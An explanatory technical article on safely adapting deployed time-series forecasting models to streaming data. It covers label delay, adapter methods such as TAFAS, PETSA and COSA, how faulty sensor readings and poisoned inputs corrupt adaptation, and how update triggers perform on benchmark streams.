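# Safe Test-Time Adaptation for Streaming Forecasting Models

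## What does it mean to adapt a forecasting model while it is in use?

Engineers usually train a forecasting model once, on historical data, and then run it with fixed parameters. But the process that generates the data keeps changing, as when a factory adds a night shift or a city opens a new road. Test-time adaptation means changing a deployed model, or a small module attached to it, using the data that arrive during use, so that the forecasts account for such changes.

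For example, a meter records electricity consumption at one customer's site every hour, and every hour a model forecasts the next 96 hours. The *forecast origin* is the time step at which the model makes a forecast. The model's input is a *context window* of the most recent readings, often 96 steps long in this literature. The *horizon*, H, is the number of future steps that one forecast covers, here 96. The *frozen model* is the original forecaster with its parameters unchanged. It is the baseline for judging adaptation, which is *harmful* when it results in a higher error than the frozen model's on the same forecasts.

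The usual measure of error is the mean squared error. For one forecast of one variable, with forecast values ŷ and observed values y, it is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\hat y_h - y_h)^2$$

Researchers normally standardise the data first, so an error of 1 equals one standard deviation of the training data. Squaring the errors gives large ones much more weight, so one error of 3 counts as much as 225 errors of 0.2. This affects learning as well as scoring, because many adaptation methods update the model by reducing the squared error.

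### The outcome arrives by itself, but late

Test-time adaptation began mostly in image classification, where the correct labels are usually unavailable after deployment because a person would have to label each picture. Vision methods therefore adapt using unlabelled inputs. Jeon, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *DBCM*, a preprint of October 2026, that these methods commonly adjust the classifier to make its predicted class probabilities more decisive (lower in entropy). Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation* that this does not carry over to forecasting, where the outputs are plain numbers without class probabilities. Forecasting also does not need this approach, because the true values become known over time. For a 30-day forecast of electricity use, the first week of true figures is available after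 seven days and the full set after 30.

However, nobody checks these labels, whereas a person who annotates a picture at least looks at it. A reading from a faulty meter can therefore become a training target.

The timing is easiest to follow for one forecast, issued at midnight at the start of Monday:

- **Monday, 00:00.** The forecast goes out. It runs to the end of Thursday.
- **Tuesday, 00:00.** The first 24 of the 96 outcomes exist. They form a *partial label*.
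- **Friday, 00:00.** The last outcome has come in and the label has *matured*. No honest method can learn from the complete forecast before this point.
- **Saturday, 00:00.** If the utility needs a day to collect and verify its readings, the matured label becomes usable only now.

*Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026), also a preprint of October 2026, uses d for this *label delay*. An adapter may use the full label of the forecast issued at step s only from step s + d. Without a lag in the data pipeline, d equals H, and in the Saturday case d is 120. A lag also shortens partial labels, so with a one-day lag the partial label on Tuesday at midnight is still empty. In the paper's set-up, the lag affects only the labels, and the forecaster's inputs stay fresh. Some earlier evaluations of online forecasting in effect used d = 1, which lets a method train on 95 hours that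 have not happened yet and makes its results look better than they are.

The delay only partly hides a change. If the load shifts at 1 a.m. on Monday, the new level appears in a matured label within the hour, but only as the last step of a forecast issued the previous Thursday. The first label that lies wholly after the change is not ready until Friday, when the model has already issued nearly a hundred more forecasts.

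### What an update may change

An adapted model has parameters θ₀ + Δθ, where θ₀ is the original parameters and Δθ is the change made by adaptation. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat et al., 2026) separates methods that change some or all of the original weights from methods that add trainable parts to a mostly frozen model. It classifies test-time adaptation as the first kind, but most papers on forecasting adapters use the term for the second.

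Updating every weight is the most flexible way to adapt a model, but it lets a few days of readings change the model's response to any input, including inputs unrelated to those days.

A narrower option is to update only the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into the forecast. *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) describes one such method, SOLID. Before each forecast, SOLID finds past samples from a similar context whose outcomes are already complete and fine-tunes the output layer on them. The researchers found that tuning this layer alone was faster and consistently more accurate. They attributed the better accuracy to less overfitting.

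An *adapter* is a small trainable module that corrects the input or output of a model whose original weights stay frozen. Kim and colleagues chose this approach to preserve what the forecaster had learned from its long training history. An adapter whose correction starts at zero reproduces the frozen forecast exactly at first, and an operator can return to that forecast by switching the adapter off. Keeping the weights frozen also distinguishes this approach from online forecasting, a neighbouring field that trains the forecaster itself on the incoming stream (Wang, Xu and colleagues, *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, preprint, May 2026).

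### TAFAS, PETSA and COSA

TAFAS is the method of Kim and colleagues, published at the AAAI conference in 2025. It places one module in front of the frozen model and one behind it. The front module corrects the context window X:

$$X' = X + \tanh(\alpha)\,(WX + b)$$

With a 96-hour window, W is a 96 × 96 matrix, so each corrected hour can depend on all the original ones. The rear module applies the same formula to the forecast. W and b start at zero, and every variable has its own W, b and α. The factor tanh(α) is the *gate*, a number between −1 and 1 that scales the correction. It changes only when the adapter updates, so it does not respond to the current reading.

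TAFAS learns from partial and matured labels together. Its loss is the sum of two MSEs, one over the observed part of a recent forecast and one over the latest batch of forecasts whose outcomes are all complete. The dominant period in the data determines how long a partial label TAFAS waits for. After the update, TAFAS recomputes the current batch of forecasts and replaces the predictions for hours that still lie ahead. The reported scores use these revised predictions, a convention that Jeon and colleagues also adopt and state explicitly. A utility that bought power based on Monday's original forecast would not have had the revision when it bought.

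Wang and colleagues doubt that partial labels are worth using. By the time such a label is long enough to train on, later forecasts already have the same readings in their context windows. On the hours that both forecasts covered, the first forecast of a batch, even after revision, was generally less accurate than the last, which had the readings as input. They therefore recommend using only matured labels. The comparison is a fair argument against relying on revised old forecasts, but it doesn't show whether an update on partial labels improves the forecasts of the next batch, which is the other reason for making one.

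Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, a workshop paper, keep the two positions and shrink the modules. Their method, PETSA, builds W from two thin matrices, and at a horizon of 720 steps this cuts the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 33.6 against TAFAS. The gate works differently too:

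$$X' = X + \tanh(\alpha \odot X)\,W + b$$

The symbol ⊙ means that α multiplies the readings themselves, variable by variable. The gate thus responds to the current input, and it squashes that input: however extreme a reading is, it enters the correction as a number between −1 and 1. (Through the first term it still reaches the frozen model at full size.)

PETSA also learns from partial and matured labels, but with a different loss. Its main part is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the error up to 0.5 and linearly beyond that. An error of 10 gives a loss of about 4.9, compared with 50 for half the squared error. Two more terms compare the forecast with the outcome, one on frequency content and the other on correlation, mean and variance within short segments.

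Im and Kwon (2026), in *COSA*, a paper from the ICLR conference, drop the input module altogether. A change to the input has to pass through the whole frozen network before it affects the forecast, and they argue that its effect there is hard to predict. COSA corrects the forecast directly:

$$\hat Y = \hat Y_0 + \tanh(g)\,\big(W[\hat Y_0; C] + b\big)$$

Ŷ₀ is the frozen forecast and C is a short list of averages of recently observed values, ten by default. In the variant that averages over 48 steps, C summarises the last 20 days of an hourly series, five times the length of a 96-hour context window. The gate is a single number, g, that scales the whole correction, and Im and Kwon report that it moves towards zero when the computed correction spikes. The 48-step variant collects 48 forecasts with their full outcomes, then takes up to three gradient steps on the squared error. Im and Kwon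 mention partial labels only as future work, but Fentazi and colleagues found updates on them in the public code. Averaged over Im and Kwon's experiments, COSA trained about 1.21 million parameters, TAFAS about 1.25 million and PETSA about 58,000.

Researchers disagree about how long COSA waits for its labels. Im and Kwon describe the protocol as leakage-free, with updates that use only outcomes already observed. Wang and colleagues interpret it as updating the adapter on each batch of forecasts before the next batch begins. With batches of 48 and a horizon of 96, such an update would use readings up to 95 hours past the next forecast origin. Fentazi and colleagues accept the leakage-free description but changed the code to enforce the delay in their own tests.

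These gates provide less protection than their name may suggest. Each update trains the gate on the same labels as the rest of the adapter, so a bad label can open it. In TAFAS and COSA, only the multiplier is bounded, so the correction it multiplies can still grow with W.

### One jump, two explanations

Suppose the site normally uses about 100 kilowatt-hours each hour. Starting at nine on Tuesday, the meter reports 150, then 152, then 149. If the customer has switched on a cold store that will run for years, the change is *drift*, a lasting change in the process that generates the data, and the model should follow it. If a technician has entered the wrong scale factor while servicing the meter and will correct it on Thursday, the change is an *anomaly*, an observation or episode that the model should not learn from.

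The three readings are identical in both cases, and so are the frozen model's errors. The cases can be told apart only by later readings, which show whether the level stays or falls back, or by information outside the data, such as a work order. An adapter that updates immediately gives two days of better forecasts if the cold store is real. If the meter is faulty, the adapter learns a surplus of 50 percent that can remain in the forecasts after the meter is working again. Waiting avoids this error but gives up the two days of better forecasts if the cold store is real.

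Even the duration of a shift is an imperfect test of whether the load has really changed. A faulty meter that nobody repairs produces a lasting shift in the data, while a public holiday changes the real load for only a day.

Such jumps occur in the standard data. In the Electricity dataset, one customer's series changes level right where Fentazi and colleagues begin their test stream. Two frozen models that they had trained on the earlier part had MSEs of 86 and 120 over all customers, compared with 6.5 for copying the previous day's values. The shift was not the only cause of these high errors, since a model of the same design with a different training recipe scored 4.8 on that stream.

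An adaptive system has to make four decisions. The *trigger* determines whether to attempt an update at a given step. The *reliability filter* excludes, clips or down-weights samples before they affect the update. The *step size* sets how far the parameters move. The final decision is whether to keep the result. *Rejection* discards a proposed update before it affects the forecasts in use, while *rollback* restores an earlier saved state afterwards.

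### Test streams and naive baselines

Researchers test these methods on a small set of public time series. *Informer* (2020), a paper on long-range forecasting, introduced the Electricity Transformer Temperature (ETT) data. These contain the oil temperature and six load measures of transformers in two Chinese counties, recorded from July 2016 to July 2018, according to *The Power of Architecture* (2025). The dataset sizes below come from *ATFNet* (2024).

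| Stream | What it records | Variables | Interval | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Transformer load and oil temperature | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 each |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same, at finer resolution | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 each |
| Weather | Readings from a German weather station in 2020 | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
| Electricity | Consumption of individual clients | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
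| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |

*Informer* used the name Weather for a different dataset, with data from nearly 1,600 locations in the United States. The sampling intervals matter when comparing results, because a horizon of 96 steps is four days on the hourly streams, one day on ETTm1 and ETTm2, and 16 hours on Weather.

Two forecasts that need no training serve as minimum baselines. *Persistence* repeats the last observed value over the whole horizon. The *seasonal-naive* forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last season, which on these streams means the same time on the previous day. Which one is harder to beat depends on the dataset. At a horizon of 24 steps, Fentazi and colleagues measured an MSE of 1.12 for persistence and 1.48 for seasonal-naive on ETTh2. On Electricity, where the daily cycle dominates, the MSE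 was 71.8 for persistence and 6.5 for seasonal-naive.

A table that shows only the frozen and adapted models can therefore mislead. On ETTm1, the seasonal copy, which repeats yesterday's readings, had an error of 0.96, while a frozen neural forecaster had an error of 1.52. An adapter could remove a third of the frozen model's error and still do worse than the seasonal copy.

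## How do faulty observations damage a model that keeps learning?

At nine on Tuesday, the meter reports 120 kilowatt-hours, but the customer used 100. Every other reading is correct. If the forecaster is frozen, the wrong value stays in its context window for the next 96 hourly forecasts and may make some of them less accurate. After four days, the value drops out of the window, and the model is unchanged by the fault.

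The same faulty reading affects an adapter that trains on matured labels for longer. The reading is part of the outcomes of the 96 forecasts issued before it, so as their labels mature one by one over the next four days, the adapter trains on wrong labels. Then the 96 forecasts that had the reading in their context windows mature, and the adapter trains on examples where the label is correct but the input is wrong. If the adapter updates every hour and the data pipeline has no lag, one bad reading is used in 192 updates over eight days.

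A single faulty high reading can bias the adapter in opposite directions at different times. While the reading is in the labels, the recorded outcomes are too high, and the adapter learns to raise its forecasts. If the frozen model then forecasts too high because the reading is in its inputs, the correct outcomes fall below those forecasts, and the adapter learns to lower them.

A faulty observation in the model's input harms forecasts only until the input is clean again. But if the model trains on a faulty observation, its parameters change, which makes forecasts worse even when their inputs are correct, until later updates undo the change.

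### Three updates worked by hand

The simplest possible adapter adds one number, the offset b, to every forecast. After each hour it takes the residual r, which is the reading minus the frozen forecast, and moves b a tenth of the way towards it:

$$b \leftarrow b + 0.1\,(r - b)$$

Suppose the frozen model is exactly right, so r and b are normally 0. The faulty reading gives r = 20 and moves b to 2. Each clean hourly update then multiplies b by 0.9, so ten hours after the one-hour fault, the forecasts are still too high by 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70. Over all later updates, the excess adds up to 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, the size of the original fault. A factor smaller than 0.1 would spread the same 20 over more updates in smaller portions.

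The longer a fault lasts, the closer b gets to the size of the error. If the wrong scale factor makes the meter read 50 too high for two days, b reaches 49.7. Repairing the meter does not reset b, which takes 22 correct readings to fall below 5.

This example treats each reading as a separate label. With a 96-hour horizon, the reading appears in 96 overlapping labels, and an adapter with a single offset would normally move toward the mean residual of each label. (A gradient step on the mean squared error does this, and a learning rate of 0.05 gives the factor of 0.1.) An error of 20 in one hour raises the mean over 96 hours by only 20/96, or 0.21. The first affected label moves b by 0.02. After ten labels b is at 0.14, and it then levels off just below 0.21. It starts to decay once the last label containing the reading has been processed.

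The peak is about a tenth as high as in the first example, but the error lasts about 96 updates. Fifty updates after the fault, b is still 0.21 too high, compared with 0.01 in the first example. The total surplus is again 20.

Averaging helps only an adapter that shares one offset across the horizon. If each of the 96 steps has its own offset, every offset jumps by the full 2, but at a different time. The first label to mature after the fault has the bad reading as its last step, so the offset for forecasts 96 hours ahead jumps first. The offset for forecasts one hour ahead jumps last, nearly four days after the meter has recovered. By then, an operator won't find the cause of the error in the latest readings.

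The third adapter multiplies instead of adding. It forecasts y as wx, where x is its input, and a gradient step changes the slope w by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,x\,(y - wx)$$

where η is the learning rate. If the correct slope is w\* and the label is correct, then y = w\*x, and substituting this gives

$$w_{\text{new}} - w^* = (1 - \eta x^2)\,(w - w^*)$$

Each update multiplies the error in the slope by 1 − ηx². With η = 0.1 and x = 1, the factor is 0.9, so the error shrinks by a tenth. With x = 10, the factor is −9, so a slope that was 0.1 too high becomes 0.9 too low. A second input of the same size would leave it 8.1 too high. After only the first such input, it takes 21 updates at ordinary inputs of 1 to shrink the error from 0.9 back to 0.1.

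The label here was correct, but the input was so large that the step overshot, which happens whenever x² exceeds 2/η. At this learning rate the limit is an input of about 4.5, or 4.5 standard deviations if the data are standardised. A real heat wave could produce an input above that limit, and so could a broken sensor.

A faulty input is worse, because the label no longer matches it. Suppose the slope is correct at 1, the true input is 1 and the sensor reports 10. The model predicts 10 but the outcome is 1, so the update to the slope is 0.1 × 10 × (1 − 10) = −9. This single update moves the slope from 1 to −8, and it takes 43 ordinary updates to return to within 0.1 of the correct value. Methods that shrink the step for large inputs avoid this overshoot.

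### Spikes, level shifts and freezes

Most tests with faulty data use three kinds of fault. A *spike* is an isolated wrong reading, like the one at nine on Tuesday. It produces a large residual, but when high and low spikes occur at random, their effects on an offset partly cancel.

In a *level shift*, all readings over a period are too high or too low by the same amount, for example because of a wrong scale factor. The residuals all have the same sign, so the updates accumulate.

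In a *freeze*, the sensor repeats one value. Each reading is plausible by itself, and the damage depends on what the adapter can express. Suppose consumption ranges from 60 at night to 140 in the afternoon, with an average of 100, and the meter freezes at 140. An adapter with only an offset learns the average gap of 40. An adapter with a slope and an intercept can fit the stuck readings perfectly with a slope of 0 and an intercept of 140, as long as the frozen model's own forecasts keep following the daily cycle. Because this more flexible adapter has fitted the fault more closely, it has lost the daily cycle and predicts 140 for three in the morning when the meter works again.

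Real faults are often messier than these. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, a preprint, built a benchmark of what they call structural faults, which have a shape in time or spread between variables. They define four families:

- **Time-warped shock.** An event builds up, peaks and decays, and a buffer in the data pipeline may displace it in time.
- **Dependency-fracture shock.** The relations between variables break while each series still looks plausible alone. A market shock that changes which asset leads and which follows is their example.
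- **Regime-transition missingness.** Readings go missing in blocks just when the system changes state, as when a power grid enters emergency operation.
- **Cascading sensor-to-system failure.** An error in one sensor affects the systems that depend on it and causes further faults there.

Some of these faults temporarily corrupt the observations, and others change the mechanism that generates the data. The benchmark covers 21 models, six datasets and five difficulty levels, and compares each model's error on clean and faulted versions of the same input.

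Zhao and colleagues corrupt only the context window and always use the uncorrupted future values as the target. They also define the test for a forecaster that is a fixed function of its input, with no update step. The benchmark therefore measures the temporary kind of harm and can't show what a model would learn from a bad label.

Within that limit, Zhao and colleagues found that models with lower error on clean data tended to be less robust. The model with the second-lowest clean error became the worst of all under structural faults. Faults in the observations left the ranking of the models mostly unchanged, while faults in the mechanism reshuffled it and accounted for every failure that the benchmark classes as catastrophic. Foundation models, which are trained on many series and then forecast new ones without further training, were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile.

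One possible reason is that a foundation model has to infer how an unfamiliar series behaves from the context window. Close attention to recent readings helps when they are accurate, but it also makes the forecast more vulnerable to faults. The placement of the faults also makes the results worse than they would be in daily operation. Zhao and colleagues score each candidate window for changes in trend or variance, closeness to a peak or trough of the cycle, internal volatility, and how far the forecast moves when they hide the window, then place the fault in one of the highest-scoring windows. A randomly timed sensor failure would usually hit a less important window.

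Adapters often sit on top of foundation models, so given these findings, switching an adapter off is only a partial fix. It removes what the adapter has learned, but the frozen model still has the faulty readings in its context window.

### A test that corrupts only the labels

In *The Premise Is the Problem* (preprint, October 2026), Han, Li and colleagues corrupted the labels and left the inputs unchanged. Every run used the same stored forecasts from the frozen model, so any extra error had to come from what the adapter had learned.

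Their adapter gives each step h of a 96-step horizon its own slope and intercept:

$$\hat y_h = a_h f_h + c_h$$

Here f_h is the frozen model's forecast for that step. All slopes start at 1 and all intercepts at 0, which reproduces the frozen forecast. There are 192 numbers to learn, and a Kalman filter learns them. This is a classical method that keeps an estimate together with a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. After each label it makes the update

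$$\begin{pmatrix} a_h \\ c_h \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} a_h \\ c_h \end{pmatrix} + K_h\,(y_h - \hat y_h), \qquad K_h = \frac{P_h x_h}{x_h^\top P_h x_h + R_h}$$

where x_h contains f_h and the number 1, P_h is the uncertainty about the slope and intercept, and R_h is the noise that the filter expects in the label. The gain K_h does the job of the fixed 0.1 in the first example. It is large when the filter is unsure of its estimates and small when it considers the labels noisy. Because the input also appears in the denominator, one update can remove at most the whole error on its own label, and cannot overshoot it like the gradient step in the third example.

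To follow drift, the filter must also discount older labels. Before each update it raises the uncertainty P_h, partly by dividing it by a forgetting factor between 0.90 and 1. A factor of 0.95 gives the filter an effective memory of about 20 forecasts. The filter learns this factor and its noise settings from the same labels as the slopes and intercepts, so a bad label can also do harm by changing how strongly the filter reacts to later labels.

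Han and colleagues tested this adapter with three foundation models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) on five streams: ETTh2, ETTm1, Weather, Electricity and Traffic. The models forecast one variable per stream from a context window of 96 steps. Each of the 15 combinations ran with three random seeds, for a total of 45 runs per type and amount of contamination. In the realistic version of the test, the adapter receives each label 96 steps after the forecast. In a second version, which they use only for diagnosis, it receives the complete label at the time of the forecast.

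The researchers contaminated 1, 5 or 10 percent of the labels in three ways. They measured the size of the contamination in units of a robust version of the standard deviation, computed from the clean labels separately for each horizon step.

- **Spikes** move isolated, randomly chosen labels up or down by six units.
- **A level shift** moves a continuous block of labels by three units. The direction is random for each horizon step, so some steps go up and others go down.
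- **A freeze** repeats the first label of a block until the block ends.

On ETTh2, 5 percent of the test stream is 646 labels. These labels are scattered over a year and a half of hourly data when the faults are spikes, but form one 27-day block when the fault is a shift or freeze.

Every contaminated run has a *clean twin*, a run with the same foundation model, stream and seed but no contamination. The difference in error between the two is the effect of the bad labels. Some runs go so far wrong that a final error would mean little. From step 200 onwards, Han and colleagues therefore stop a run and count it as diverged if its average squared error so far exceeds 100 times that of the seasonal-naive forecast.

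### What the bad labels did

Of the 45 runs with delayed feedback, 5 percent spikes and no safeguards, one diverged and the other 44 finished with a higher error than their clean twins. The table gives the average error of the contaminated runs as a multiple of the twin's error, for all three kinds of fault at 5 percent.

| Stream | Spikes | Level shift | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
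| ETTm1 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Weather | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Electricity | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Traffic | 3.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |

The spike column is the clearest evidence of lasting damage. The inputs were clean and the bad labels were isolated, so the extra error must have come from forecasts made after the adapter learned from those labels.

The multiples for shifts and freezes are averages over the whole test stream, so they hide how large the errors were at the time. On ETTh2, the level shift covered 5 percent of the labels and added 141 percent to the average error. If nearly all of that increase came during the 27-day fault and shortly afterwards, the extra error in that period averaged about 28 times the twin's overall error. The averages combine errors during the fault with errors after it, so they do not show how long the damage lasted once a shift or freeze ended.

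Freezes did the least harm on every stream except Weather, where no fault had much effect. This may be because a frozen label repeats a real earlier label and stays within the normal range of the data.

Bad labels added little to the adapter's error on Weather, but that error was already large without them. In the clean runs, it was about 2, 4 and 36 times the frozen model's error, depending on the foundation model. None of these clean runs crossed the divergence limit, so an adapter can have 36 times the error of the frozen model and still count as having survived.

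The one run that diverged was also on Weather. The limit stopped it at the first check, at step 200, when the adapter had been learning for only about a hundred steps. The running average still covered so few forecasts that a few terrible ones could dominate it.

In the same experiments, Han and colleagues ran an adapter trained by ordinary gradient steps, also without safeguards. Across all types and amounts of contamination, 17 of its 450 runs diverged under delayed feedback, compared with one of 450 for the Kalman filter. This is consistent with the third worked example, since a gradient step has no denominator to limit its size, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

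Error can grow faster than the amount of contamination. On ETTm1 in the diagnostic version, a 5 percent spike rate added 2.7 times the twin's error, and a 10 percent rate added 19 times. In the simple offset example, doubling the number of random spikes would only about double the added squared error, so the filter's steeper increase must have another cause. Its forgetting factor and noise settings, which it learns from the same bad labels, are obvious candidates.

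### How far the result carries

The 45 runs use only five streams and three models, so they amount to fewer than 45 independent tests. The seeds vary only the details of a run, including where the contamination falls. Still, bad labels worsened performance in every combination of stream and model, so the result does not depend on one unlucky stream.

Even with clean labels, the adapter had a higher error than the frozen model in all 15 combinations under delayed feedback. All 45 contaminated runs were therefore cases of harmful adaptation, but the spikes only increased an existing loss. Han and colleagues also ran ORCA, another published adapter, on the same clean streams with the same delay, and it reduced the frozen model's error by 5 to 29 percent everywhere except on Weather. An adapter that works in clean conditions has more accuracy to lose from bad labels but may also resist them better,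 so the Kalman results don't show how much bad labels would harm it.

A bigger reservation, which Han and colleagues point out, is that their contamination does not imitate one continuous sensor failure. They first cut the stream into overlapping labels and then corrupted some of the labels. The reading for nine o'clock on Tuesday, for example, appears in 96 labels, and the test can make it wrong in one and leave it correct in the other 95. A real meter fault would put the same wrong value into all 96 labels and into the context windows, which the test left clean.

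In the test, 5 percent of the 96-step labels contain bad data and the other 95 percent are completely clean. If 5 percent of the individual readings were wrong at random times instead, 99 percent of the labels would contain at least one bad reading. Even if only 1 percent were wrong, 62 percent of the labels would. An adapter with separate parameters for each horizon step would get about the same number of bad values either way. But a safeguard that accepts or rejects whole labels has a much easier task in the test than it would have with a real sensor, which matters when interpreting the results for filters on these streams.

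Between them, the two preprints cover a faulty input with a clean target and a faulty label with a clean input. A broken sensor produces both faults, in the order described at the start, but neither experiment combines them.

### When somebody wants the model to learn the wrong thing

Unlike a sensor fault, an attacker can choose the data that do the most damage to the model, which researchers call *poisoning*. Ordinary poisoning requires access to the training set, but a model that adapts in use trains on whatever it receives, so the attacker only needs to send it data.

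Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, showed that an attacker can damage image classifiers that keep learning by feeding them altered images. The attacker cannot inspect the target model or see its outputs, but knows roughly what kind of data it was trained on. The attacker uses this knowledge to build a substitute model, crafts slightly altered images against it and submits them to the real one. Ten such images reduced one classifier's performance from 76.20 to 41.83 percent. That classifier adapts by rotating each incoming image and learning to predict the rotation, which changes the same features it uses for classification. When the attack was limited to a tenth of the incoming images, performance fell by about 6 percentage points. All four adaptation methods in the study were vulnerable, and none of the four defences tested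 was effective.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such studies gave the attacker too much knowledge and control. Cong and colleagues had submitted all their poisoned images before normal adaptation began. Another attack from 2023 relied on the model's current weights and other users' images. Su and colleagues let the attacker know the original model but not its adapted weights or other users' data, and they mixed the poisoned images into the normal traffic. Under these conditions, the adaptation methods were more robust to existing attacks than earlier work had suggested.

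That correction changes the estimated size of the threat but does not eliminate it. Su and colleagues then designed an attack that follows their own restrictions, and it did more damage than the earlier attacks. They still consider the risk significant.

Both papers test image classifiers, so their percentages do not transfer to forecasting. A forecaster could be easier to poison, because someone who tampers with a meter controls both the forecaster's inputs and its labels. The classifiers adapt without labels, so an attacker controls only their inputs. But a forecaster could also be harder to poison, because a meter delivers one reading an hour and the attacker cannot send ten at once. The false readings may also have to look believable to whoever pays the bill. A slow, steady exaggeration would look believable, and the offset in the first example would adjust to match all of it.

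## When should the model update?

A faulty reading can change an adapter only through an update, so updating less often offers some protection. But the model also has to update to follow drift, and a rule that blocks updates while a meter is broken may also block them after a real change in demand, such as a customer switching on a cold store.

An update trigger can use the clock, the forecast error, the inputs, the model's uncertainty or the expected benefit of an update. The experiments in this section measure how well triggers respond to drift. None of them added sensor faults to the stream, so we have to infer from a trigger's rule how it would respond to a fault.

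### Every step, or on a schedule

The simplest rule is to update whenever a new label arrives. This is hard to beat on clean data because it reacts to every change, but it also learns from every fault in the data, and it is slow. In *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, preprint, October 2026), a forecaster for cloud computing loads processed 258 samples per second with frozen weights and 89 when it updated after every sample.

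A fixed schedule updates every k steps, which saves most of the time that updating at every step would take. However, the timing doesn't depend on the state of the stream. An update due at ten o'clock runs even if the meter failed at nine, and after a real change the adapter may wait almost k steps to update. A schedule also doesn't necessarily reduce exposure to faults, because if each update trains on all the labels since the last one, the bad labels are still in the batch.

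TAFAS sets its update schedule from the data. It applies a Fourier transform to the context window, finds the strongest frequency and waits for one full period of outcomes before it updates. In a 96-hour window, a daily cycle repeats four times, so the period is 24 hours. Each partial label then covers a whole day, so the adapter does not learn from the low night-time load alone.

Because this schedule depends on the readings, a fault can alter it. A large enough jump halfway through the window makes one cycle per window the strongest frequency, so the wait grows from one day to four. For a load that swings smoothly between 60 and 140 kilowatt-hours, a jump of about 63 kilowatt-hours is enough.

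### An error trigger, step by step

A trigger based on forecast error compares recent errors with normal ones. For the hourly meter, it could have these settings:

1. **Reference window.** Over a period of normal operation, the frozen model's one-hour-ahead forecasts miss by 5 kilowatt-hours on average.
2. **Recent window.** Every hour, the trigger averages the last four errors.
3. **Threshold.** It fires when this average exceeds 1.5 times the reference, or 7.5.
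4. **Waiting period.** After an update, it cannot fire again for four hours.

The table shows the first three settings applied to two series. In one, the meter reads 20 too high at hour 5 and is otherwise correct. In the other, a slow drift adds 0.25 to the error every hour, starting at hour 1.

| Hour | Error with one spike | Mean of last four | Error under slow drift | Mean of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
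| 4 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.00 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 25 | **10.0** | 6.25 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 5 | **10.3** | 6.50 | 6.1 |
| 7 | 4 | **9.8** | 6.75 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 6 | **10.0** | 7.00 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.25 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.50 | 7.1 |
| 11 | 4 | 5.0 | 7.75 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 6 | 5.0 | 8.00 | **7.6** |

The spike causes a false trigger at hour 5. The waiting period prevents three more at hours 6, 7 and 8, which would occur because the same error is still in the window. But the update at hour 5 comes at the worst moment, when the faulty reading is the newest label. Under slow drift, the trigger fires only at hour 12, when the error is already 60 percent above normal.

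Lengthening the recent window to 24 errors raises the threshold a single error must exceed to cause a false trigger from 15 to 65, but it delays detection of the drift until hour 22. Replacing the mean with the median is a better fix for single spikes. The spike in this series then no longer triggers an update, and the drift still triggers one at hour 12. The median does not help against a wrong scale factor, which raises every error and so triggers an update just as real drift would.

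The forecast horizon also adds a delay. If all errors suddenly double from 5 to 10, the trigger above fires in the third hour. A trigger that uses the average error of complete 96-hour forecasts, with the same threshold, fires in the fiftieth hour, because a forecast's average error doesn't pass 7.5 until about half of its outcomes come after the change.

### AdaptLSTM on cloud workloads

Miao and colleagues tested a trigger of this kind on traces from Alibaba's data centres. Their model, an LSTM (a type of recurrent neural network), uses the last 12 minutes of processor, memory, disk and network load on 301 machines to forecast the next four minutes. The trigger fires when the mean of up to 20 recent errors exceeds a reference, the model's mean absolute error (MAE) on validation data (0.1639 on the first trace). Each update takes one gradient step on the network's weights and clears the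 stored errors, which also creates a waiting period before the next update. As printed, the rule needs 20 new errors before it can fire again, which allows at most 15 updates in the 301 test steps. The paper reports more updates than that, which is consistent with the minimum of five errors in its list of settings.

Miao and colleagues created sudden drift by multiplying the loads by 1.5 halfway through the test. The frozen model had an MAE of 0.1776, and updating at every step reduced it to 0.1641. AdaptLSTM reached 0.1674 with 42 updates, compared with 0.1695 for a fixed schedule with 43 updates.

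That advantage is small, and another comparison in the same preprint makes it doubtful. In that second comparison, updating every eight steps, 37 times in total, gave a lower error than AdaptLSTM under gradual, recurring and mixed drift. Under gradual drift, the errors were 0.1665 for the schedule and 0.1678 for AdaptLSTM. But the first comparison gives an error of 0.1687 for a schedule with 36 updates under the same drift. The errors of these two nearly identical schedules differ by as much as the gain credited to the detector, and the preprint does not explain why.

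The second trace, which covers containers instead of machines, provides better evidence for the trigger. Under sudden drift, AdaptLSTM had an MAE of 0.0261 with about 31 updates, while the eight-step schedule had an MAE of 0.0383 with 37. AdaptLSTM also beat the schedule in the other three scenarios.

On the first trace, the trigger fired 35 times without injected drift, so the injected jump seems to account for only a few of the 42 updates. The trigger fired so often because its threshold was the average normal error, which ordinary fluctuations often exceed. With the threshold raised by 30 percent, the model updated only three times, and its error was no better than the frozen model's.

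The trigger also fired late and sometimes not at all. Miao and colleagues inspected 20 cases in which AdaptLSTM did clearly worse than updating at every step. Most commonly, the drift was gradual and the trigger fired 30 to 50 steps after it began. On the container trace without injected drift, the trigger never fired and the MAE stayed at 0.0312, while updating at every step reduced it to 0.0139. Miao and colleagues interpret this as correct behavior on a stable stream. But an error trigger only detects when a model gets worse, so it could not detect that updating would have greatly improved this one.

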